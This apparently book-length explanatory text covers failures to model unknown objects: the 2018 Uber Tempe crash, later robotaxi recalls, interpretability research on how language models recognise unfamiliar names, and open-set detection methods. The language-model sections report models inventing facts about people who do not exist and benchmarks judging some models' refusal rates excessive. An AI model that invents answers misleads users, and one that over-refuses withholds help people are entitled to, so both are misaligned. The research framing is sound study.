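On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in the investigators' factual file, *Vehicle Automation Report*, and in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

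The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the system had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its label. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane.

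When an object's label changed, the system ignored the object's tracking history. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and considered them possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

According to the NTSB's table of recorded data, the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking towards that lane from the left.

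| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
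| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer right to go around the object. This would have been reasonable if the object had been static, but the woman was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency for the first time.

The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, even the system's maximum permitted braking could not have prevented the collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per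 hour.

### Failures of identity, type and behaviour

Like an open-universe model, the system could add objects that nobody had listed in advance. It added this one 5.6 seconds before impact, but its inferences about the object were wrong.

One mistake was that the software treated the woman as a new object each time her label changed, discarding its earlier observations of her. The "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and the "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds were both her. A new object has only one recorded position, which gives no information about speed or direction, so the system could not use the several seconds in which it had observed her crossing the road.

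The system also made mistakes about her type. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and the labels it did use led to wrong predictions. When it labelled her "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the lane. Even the label "other", which meant that the system did not know what the object was, came with the strong assumption that the object would stay where it was.

The type errors mattered even when the system had some tracking history. The system labeled the object a "vehicle" from 4.2 to 3.9 seconds, long enough to use its earlier positions, and then predicted that it would travel along the left lane. A history longer than those 0.3 seconds might have outweighed the assumed goal, but the record does not show whether it would have.

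The system included pedestrians as a type, but it gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that such a person would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. The missing goal would therefore have mattered less if the label had been correct and stable.

The NTSB states that because the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the system never labelled her as a pedestrian. This explanation is hard to interpret because the NTSB also says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The clearest conclusion is that the design lacked that goal. It is less clear why the sensor data never produced the right label.

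Uber's software did not account for jaywalking, even though Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included dummies that did so.

### No fault to report

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, although it could alert the operator to some problems. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A sensor error, a problem with recording data, or the approaching edge of the mapped area could trigger such an alert. In the last seconds before the crash, the sensors were working and the car was on its mapped route.

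The repeated changes of label could have served as a warning, since a real car does not turn into a bicycle, but the software handled each change as an ordinary update. The NTSB's table shows wrong predictions without any fault signal. The alert 0.2 seconds before impact announced the slowdown, not a problem with the earlier predictions. The table contains labels and paths but no probabilities, so it does not show whether the software was as confident as the model of the two helicopters.

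### The other causes and the fix

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the software's predictions. Her phone, which was streaming a video, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

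They also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's group assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The NTSB traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture.
- The woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

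Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Losing this safeguard mattered so much because it did not depend on Uber's labels or predicted paths.

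When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history even when the object's label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The system no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid. Volvo's safety systems stayed on.

Keeping the history is a more general fix for path prediction than adding the new goal. It helps with any object whose label is wrong or uncertain, whereas the new goal covers one behaviour that the developers had left out.

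Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the replay does not show which change made the difference. The replay also tested the software on a situation its developers had already studied closely.

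### Later cases on public roads

A similar error in predicting behaviour caused a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car. No one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a notice to the US road-safety regulator, describes the fault. When another car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, the robotaxi might then be unable to avoid the car.

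The software could represent cars and had detected this one, so being able to add more cars to its model would not have helped. It needed to assign a higher probability to a car creeping forward and then stopping. Zoox confirmed the cause within three days and had updated all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April.

On the recall form, Zoox answered "Not Applicable" to the question about what warning can occur before such a fault. The answer is consistent with a silent failure, but it is weak evidence because the question suits defects that a driver might notice, for example from a noise or a warning light. The answer also doesn't show what the software recorded internally.

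An earlier recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, concerned a towed vehicle that had its rear wheels turned and stayed at an angle to the vehicle towing it. Towed vehicles normally follow directly behind, and Waymo's robotaxis could predict this one's motion incorrectly.

In May 2025, Zoox reported a problem similar to the loss of history in Tempe. An electric-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could stop detecting a person lying next to the vehicle and drive off. A driving system that distinguished undetected objects from absent ones, as the radar models do, would still assign some probability to a person being there after its sensors lost them.

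Clear public examples of failures caused by a missing object type are harder to find. In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. But Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the remedy as an improvement to an existing ability to detect smoke, so the software already had some representation of smoke. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Some may have failed to recognise the zone, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Adding new object types would not help a vehicle that recognises a construction zone and still drives into it, because the fault is in its decisions.

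## Language models and entities they do not know

A language model contains no list of people, films or cities. It builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Yet to answer "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" sensibly, it has to distinguish whether it has facts about the person named. If it fails, it may give a precise birth date for someone who does not exist. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

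### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between. The "unknown" entities were therefore real ones whose attributes the model failed to recall.

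Each layer of a language model represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a property. Ferrando and colleagues looked for meaningful directions using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

They read the activations at the last token of each name. A direction's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. For example, a direction active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85. They picked the direction with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so it had to work for songs and cities as well as players. They then swapped the two groups to find a direction for unknown entities. The best directions of both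 kinds were in the middle layers.

The researchers then tested the directions on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They also included Llama 3.1 8B in this test, an open model from Meta in which they had found similar directions.

| Model | "Unknown" direction active | "Known" direction active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

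The directions respond correctly on average, but in both Gemma models the "unknown" direction was inactive on almost half of the new songs.

### Pushing on the directions

To test whether the directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which here meant adding a multiple of one direction to the activations while the chat version of a model processed a question. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations.

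In tests of 100 questions about unknown entities, steering Gemma 2 2B along an "unknown" direction raised its refusal rate to almost 100% for all four entity types. The same steering made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

Pushing towards "known" had much less effect, reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's evidence for invented facts about fictitious people is a single example, a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Gemma declined to answer a question about him without the push, but invented an answer with it. This example shows that the push can make the model invent an answer, but not how often this happens.

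The effect of steering also depends on its strength, in ways that are hard to predict. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no facts about. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, and at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

The directions seem to influence recall as well as refusal. Some of a model's components, called attention heads, copy attributes from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names, and pushing a known name towards "unknown" reduced the weight it received. The directions came from a version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing signal.

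### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the model with an approximation made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence one another on particular questions.

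When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and declines to answer because it has no record of him. The trace shows a group of "can't answer" features behind this reply. The model declines by default because other features, active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, turn this group on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect.

For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated these features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

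The default depends on the conversation format. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the same model wrote "Pickleball".

A familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

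The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these.

### The same signal in newer models

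Steering had a stronger effect on a newer Gemma model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Without steering, the model declined 24% of the questions about well-known athletes, 81% about obscure ones and 64% about invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for the well-known athletes to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered all three rates to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Steering by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal and mostly produced garbled text.

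This is much better evidence than the Wilson Brown example that a familiarity signal can cause a model to invent facts. But the direction came from the same athletes used to test it, so the effect may be somewhat smaller for other names.

The signal can also be present without affecting the answers. Brzezinka collected 400 answers about invented Polish people and places from each of four models. Gemma-4-12B declined 246 times, while Qwen3-14B, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B never declined. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations of those three models could tell real names from invented ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 79% for a classifier that used only the spelling. The three models apparently lack a link from the signal to a refusal.

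Even in Gemma-4, refusals depend on more than familiarity. The model declined 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied when the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never declined any of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Steering its activations made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. For this model, steering seems to control mainly how the answer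 begins. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction does not seem to carry the facts themselves.

Declining may not be the default in every model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on unanswerable questions, such as ones whose source text lacked the answer. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed against it, often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This order is the reverse of the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a good reason not to generalise from Haiku. The results don't directly contradict each other, though, because these questions did not involve unknown names and developers train their models differently.

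*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that models strongly prefer specific completions to vague ones for both known and unknown entities, even though classifiers can tell the two groups apart using the models' activations. A vaguer answer, such as a country instead of a city, would be wrong less often.

### How often models invent an answer

Rates of invented answers differ widely between models. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Gemma 3 gave invented answers in 73.3% of cases, Mistral in 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. The rate for the six main models also depended on the wording of the question. It was 33.4% when they were asked what a concept means and 16.2% when they were asked whether it exists.

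A model can achieve a low rate of invention by declining to answer every question, so a low rate is not enough by itself. In *PhantomBench*, the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more on real ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks about real entities from a database of linked facts and sorts each response into one of three groups. Two older open models were equally good at describing the entities but differed greatly in their other responses.

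| Model | Matched the entity's description | Invented | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.7% and GPT-oss-20B 55.9%. The benchmark's creators consider these rates excessive. Brzezinka's test suggests that Gemma-4 also declines too often. It declined 62% of the time on invented names and 44% of the time on real ones.

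These tests mainly cover small open models and commercial models from 2025, so they do not show how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent facts. In the tests, models that recall the same amount of knowledge can have very different error rates. Training is a likely reason. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model had been answering confidently and wrongly, then trained it on those refusals.

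### Why imitating text produces false facts

Before any such training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The result is called a base model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that good imitation leads a model to invent facts even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their argument concerns models that are calibrated, in the sense that the statements a model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements in real text would be new, so about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must also be new. For a person whose birthday the training text omits, one date is right and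 364 are wrong, and nothing in the text indicates which is right, so almost all of the model's new birthday statements will be false.

The formal result, which holds with probability at least 99%, is

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that these documents are independent draws from an unchanging source and that each contains at most one fact, which is true. The model generates text without a question to answer. The facts must also be arbitrary, like birthdays, so that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

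*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Its lower bound on the error rate starts with the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. It then subtracts three terms: the miscalibration; 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question; and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with a million. The bound is nearly the best possible, because the paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the share of questions seen once.

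The theorem's assumptions exclude many errors that users notice. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can learn to get new sums right. References to books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that their theorem gives no reason to expect invented references. The theorem therefore does not explain the Karpathy answer, which involved a famous paper.

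Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can turn a fact that appeared five times into one that appears once. The share of facts seen once then overstates the missing mass. The theorem describes an average over the kind of text or questions the model trained on, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people could see a much higher error rate.

### What abstaining changes

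Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable by pointing to systems that make no errors, such as a model that always replies "I don't know" or a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines all others. The bound does not constrain such systems because they are not calibrated. They decline far more often than the people whose writing they would otherwise imitate.

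In the theorem, calibration concerns how often a model produces each statement, not how accurately it reports its confidence. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 and declines to name one represents its uncertainty accurately, but it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense if real text usually gives a date. A user loses nothing when a model gives up this kind of calibration if the alternative is a random birthday.

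Language models still guess after further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and zero by declining. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper's survey of benchmarks does not measure how many invented answers the scoring rules cause.

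### Producing statements that were not in the training text

In *Innovation*, a follow-up published in May, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that, under the assumptions of the 2024 theorem, giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination if the model still produces new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. All the training statements are true in this setting, so a false statement must be new. Conversely, suppose the source contains at most K facts and there are U unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U. If K/U is 0.001, at least 99.9% of the model's new statements are expected to be false, whether or not it is calibrated.

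The new bound on false statements in terms of the innovation rate does not depend on the amount of training data, so it also rules out the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Under the same assumptions, the 2024 paper had only a bound that weakened as the data grew. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption to remove this dependence.

However, its connection to the missing mass is much weaker. Das and Srivastava guarantee an error rate of roughly the missing mass divided by K + 1. With a missing mass of 0.2 and a million facts, that is about one error in five million statements. If its extra assumption holds, the 2024 bound is still more informative about how often a calibrated model errs.

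The strictest assumption is that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement the source might produce, so a correct conclusion that the source would never state counts as a hallucination. A model that can reason or check its answers against a database can produce new statements that are mostly true. The paper's experiment does not test this, because it used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the judges decided only whether each generated text could be a review.

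### How far the comparison with open-universe models goes

Both a calibrated base model and a good open-universe model assign probability to things absent from their data, and the missing mass indicates how much. For a person with no recorded birthday, an open-universe model would report a distribution over all the dates, whereas a language model normally reports one draw. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation shows uncertainty that is not visible in any single answer. The closed-universe helicopter model had a more serious fault, because its posterior was itself wrong.

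Some invented answers come from a narrow distribution and are closer to the helicopter case. In Kazei's test, Qwen3-1.7B assigned an average probability of about 0.95 to the words of its five most confident invented answers, compared with 0.90 for its correct answers.

Declining to answer by default is a little like assuming that a name belongs to a new object until evidence shows otherwise. But an open-universe model represents who someone is separately from what they have done. In such a model, it could be certain that "Andrej Karpathy" refers to a known researcher while the titles of his papers remain uncertain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal.

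Another difference is that an open-universe model can assign a probability to whether a person exists, whereas the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 responds both to invented people and to real people Gemma 2 has no facts about. The features also don't provide a distribution over the number of unlisted players or songs.

Language models also differ from open-universe models in how they handle identity. In Gemma 2, "Michael Jordan" activates the "known" direction and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" one. The citation model of Pasula and colleagues allows for misspellings, so it could treat the two names as probably referring to the same person. A familiarity signal can also wrongly mark an obscure person as known when they share a famous person's name.

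## Detecting that an object is outside the model

The posterior for the two helicopters did not show that both explained the reading at kilometre 4 poorly, because the poor fit cancelled out. A predictive check examines the fit directly by comparing real data with data that the fitted model generates. A large difference suggests that the model is missing something.

### Predictive checks

The modeller first chooses a summary of the data, T, such as the average or the largest value. The program draws a parameter setting from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set, and calculates T for the simulated data. It does this R times. The p-value is then

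p = (number of simulated data sets whose T is at least as large as the real T) / R.

A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely generates data like the real data. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses this calculation to find mistakes in probabilistic programs that language models write, because these programs can run without errors and still describe the wrong model.

For the helicopters, T could be the distance from a reading to the nearest listed helicopter. The model generates a distance of 4 kilometres or more about once in 16,000 readings, so p is about 0.00006 and the model fails the check badly, despite its near-certain posterior.

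A failed check does not show what caused the failure. A third helicopter, a balloon and a faulty sensor would all give the same p-value. The software may also have computed the posterior wrongly, and *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) says these checks cannot distinguish that error from a wrong model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check also offers little guidance on how to build a better model.

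### How a flexible model passes

The helicopter model fails because its positions are fixed. If a model instead has one helicopter that could be anywhere, the posterior after a single reading is centred on that reading, wherever it is. Half of the simulated readings then fall above the real one, so p is 0.5 and the model always passes.

The problem is that the same reading is used both to fit the model and to test it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) both recommend testing on data that was not used for fitting. If the model is fitted to a reading of 0 and then tested on a reading of 10 from a second helicopter, the new reading is seven standard deviations from the prediction.

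New data do not help reveal a missing object if the model can account for that object's readings in some other way. The earlier tracker placed a single helicopter at kilometre 5, between two real ones at kilometres 0 and 10. If the tracker also learns the size of the measurement error, its estimate of the standard error converges to 5.1 kilometres with enough readings. New readings then have the same average and spread as the simulated ones, so checks of both pass.

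A different summary, the number of readings within 2 kilometres of the model's helicopter, exposes the mistake. The model predicts about 30 of every 100 readings in that range, and almost none are there. But a modeller who thinks of counting those readings probably suspects a second helicopter already. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the general point that a check's ability to detect a wrong model depends on the test functions the modeller chooses. A simple plot of one-dimensional data would also reveal the gap in the middle, but there is no equally simple plot for images.

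How the program simulates data also affects whether a check can detect a missing object. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) studies models that describe each observation by a few hidden variables. A program can simulate new data by drawing these variables from the modeller's prior or from the average of the posteriors fitted to real observations. In tests with 500 simulated data sets, the averaged posterior produced realistic data even when the model was misspecified, while the alternatives almost always failed their checks. The averaged posterior is therefore better for generating realistic data, but an alternative that fails is more useful for detecting a missing object, because the failure can reveal that the model is misspecified.

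No predictive check can find an object that has left no trace in the data.

### A catch-all for unlisted sources

A catch-all hypothesis makes "something else" one of the possible explanations. In the helicopter example, we can give it a prior probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally between the two helicopters. To calculate a posterior, we also need to know how probable a reading of 4 would be if it came from something else. Suppose the unknown source is equally likely to be anywhere along a 100-kilometre range, which gives a density of 1/100 per kilometre. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

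- catch-all: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- helicopter at kilometre 0: 0.4995 × 0.000134 = 0.000067.

The helicopter at kilometre 10 contributes almost nothing, so the catch-all has a posterior probability of about 13%.

If a second reading of 4 comes from the same source, and the source has not moved, the probability rises to 99.7%. Attributing both readings to the helicopter at kilometre 0 would require two errors of four standard deviations, while the catch-all requires only that its source be near kilometre 4.

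The catch-all covers an unknown object of any type, such as a weather balloon, whereas the open-universe model in the earlier section specifically added a third helicopter. But the calculation still relies on assumptions about the unknown object, and the table shows how much they affect the result.

| Range of possible positions | One reading of 4 | Two readings, source stays put | Two readings, source could be anywhere each time |
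|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 13% | 99.7% | 92% |
| 1,000 km | 1.5% | 97% | 10% |

Widening the range makes the catch-all less probable because that spreads its probability more thinly. The readings don't determine whether the range should be 100 kilometres or 1,000, or whether an object nobody has described stays in one place.

### Does "something else" have a likelihood?

The statistician George Barnard raised a more basic difficulty in an exchange with Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and Barnard thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Adding a catch-all hypothesis completes the list, but data can count for or against a hypothesis only if it makes predictions. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the catch-all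 is that some unknown disease causes a patient's symptoms. It is hard to say how probable a rash would be if the patient had a disease nobody has discovered.

Comparing only the likelihoods of the named hypotheses avoids the question, because it requires no complete list. But this same comparison produced the silent failure in the helicopter case.

Savage replied that people can have probabilities given "something else" as they can given any other hypothesis, though he conceded that these are likely to be vague. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn represent the vagueness explicitly by giving the catch-all a set of probability assignments instead of one. If the set contains every range from 100 to 1,000 kilometres and the source does not move, the spread in the catch-all's probability narrows as data arrive, from between 1.5% and 13% after one reading to between 97% and 99.7% after two.

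This works only if the set is fairly narrow. If it includes every possible distribution of positions, the probability after one reading could be anything from 0 to 86%. After two readings, it could still be 0, because some of these distributions put the unknown source far from kilometre 4.

In practice, the decision often depends only weakly on the density. On the side of kilometre 0 away from the other helicopter, a catch-all with a range of 100 kilometres becomes the most probable explanation for readings more than 4.4 kilometres from that point. With a range of 1,000 kilometres, the distance is 4.9 kilometres. This seems a good enough reason to include a catch-all when the measurements are simple and physics limits the possible values. The same reasoning does not apply to photographs. A catch-all that treated every arrangement of pixels as equally likely would put almost all its probability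 on random noise, so it would be a less probable explanation than the known classes for nearly any real picture.

### Open-set recognition

Learned detectors for images avoid this problem by using features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and setting a threshold from examples. The familiarity signals in language models, described in the last section, do a similar job for names.

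An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes. Open-set recognition lets it answer "unknown" instead. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, add this option to a network that someone has already trained. For each class, their method records the average and standard deviation of every feature, using the training images that the network classified correctly. It then handles a new image as follows:

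- The network picks the class with the highest score, z.
- GHOST measures how many standard deviations each feature is from that class's average, and adds up these distances to get s.
- It divides z by s and rejects the image as unknown if the result is below the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the network mistakes a different shark for a hammerhead. This shark's features are much further from the hammerhead averages than a real hammerhead's are, which lowers its final score.

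A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a known object as unknown, or it can miss an unknown object by accepting it as known. Papers on open-set recognition usually count misses as "false positives", while papers on road anomalies use that term for false alarms. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of known images, GHOST missed between 26% and 62% of unknown images, depending on the collection. Using the network's ordinary confidence instead raised the miss rate from 26% to 52% on one collection and from 62% to 75% on another.

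Training on examples of unknown objects can help a network detect them. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues trained a network with an extra "unknown" class and then applied GHOST's score. They tested the system on three benchmarks based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows the share of known images that the system both accepted and classified correctly.

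| Similarity of known and unknown classes | No rejection | 10% of unknowns missed | 1% of unknowns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.4% | 78.1% | 74.8% |
| Higher | 76.9% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Highest | 85.6% | 68.8% | 25.4% |

The system can detect 99% of unknown objects while rejecting few of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, provided the unknown objects look very different from the known ones. When they look similar, detecting 99% of them means rejecting most of those images.

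Some ways of training on unknown examples also make a network worse at recognizing the known classes. In a test on handwriting, the known classes were digits and the unknown examples included the letters i and l. Two popular training methods, which push the features of unknown examples towards zero, also pushed the features of the digit 1 towards zero. The networks then accepted and correctly classified only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the scoring method. Using the extra "unknown" class avoided the worst of this, but the share of 1s accepted and correctly classified still fell to 67% with one scoring method.

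A method's error rate on one data set is a poor guide to its error rate on another. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), PostMax had an error rate of 18% on African wildlife and 58% on Swedish wildlife, while NNGuide had 29% on the African data and 9% on the Swedish. The error rate also depends on the network that supplies the features. *Open Horizons* (2025) combined four scoring methods with three networks and found error rates from 38% to 95%, where 95% is the rate that random scores would give.

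### Open-world object detection

An image classifier names the subject of an image, while an object detector also has to find each object and draw a box around it. A detector trained on only certain classes may treat an unfamiliar object as background or give it the wrong name. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 20 classes that included cars but not trucks, and it labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

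The detector was then given a "not known" label, which covered both unfamiliar objects and background. It put a box around 61% of the unknown objects and labelled them correctly, but it discarded almost all of these boxes and reported only 0.5% of the unknown objects. The detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and empty background got a higher "not known" score than a zebra did, presumably because a zebra looks a little like a horse.

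NEST chooses the 100 boxes by a different score, the predicted overlap between each box and an object (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). It learns to predict overlap from known objects alone. The predictions carry over to new classes because a box that fits a dog tightly has much in common with a box that fits a zebra tightly. With this score, the detector found 43.5% of the unknown objects.

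Across three benchmarks, NEST found 30% to 44% of unknown objects, compared with 13% to 32% for the strongest earlier detector in each test. The benchmarks do not include a false-alarm rate, because their test images have labels for only some of the unknown objects and a box without a matching label may contain a real object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could find almost everything by covering the image with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes.

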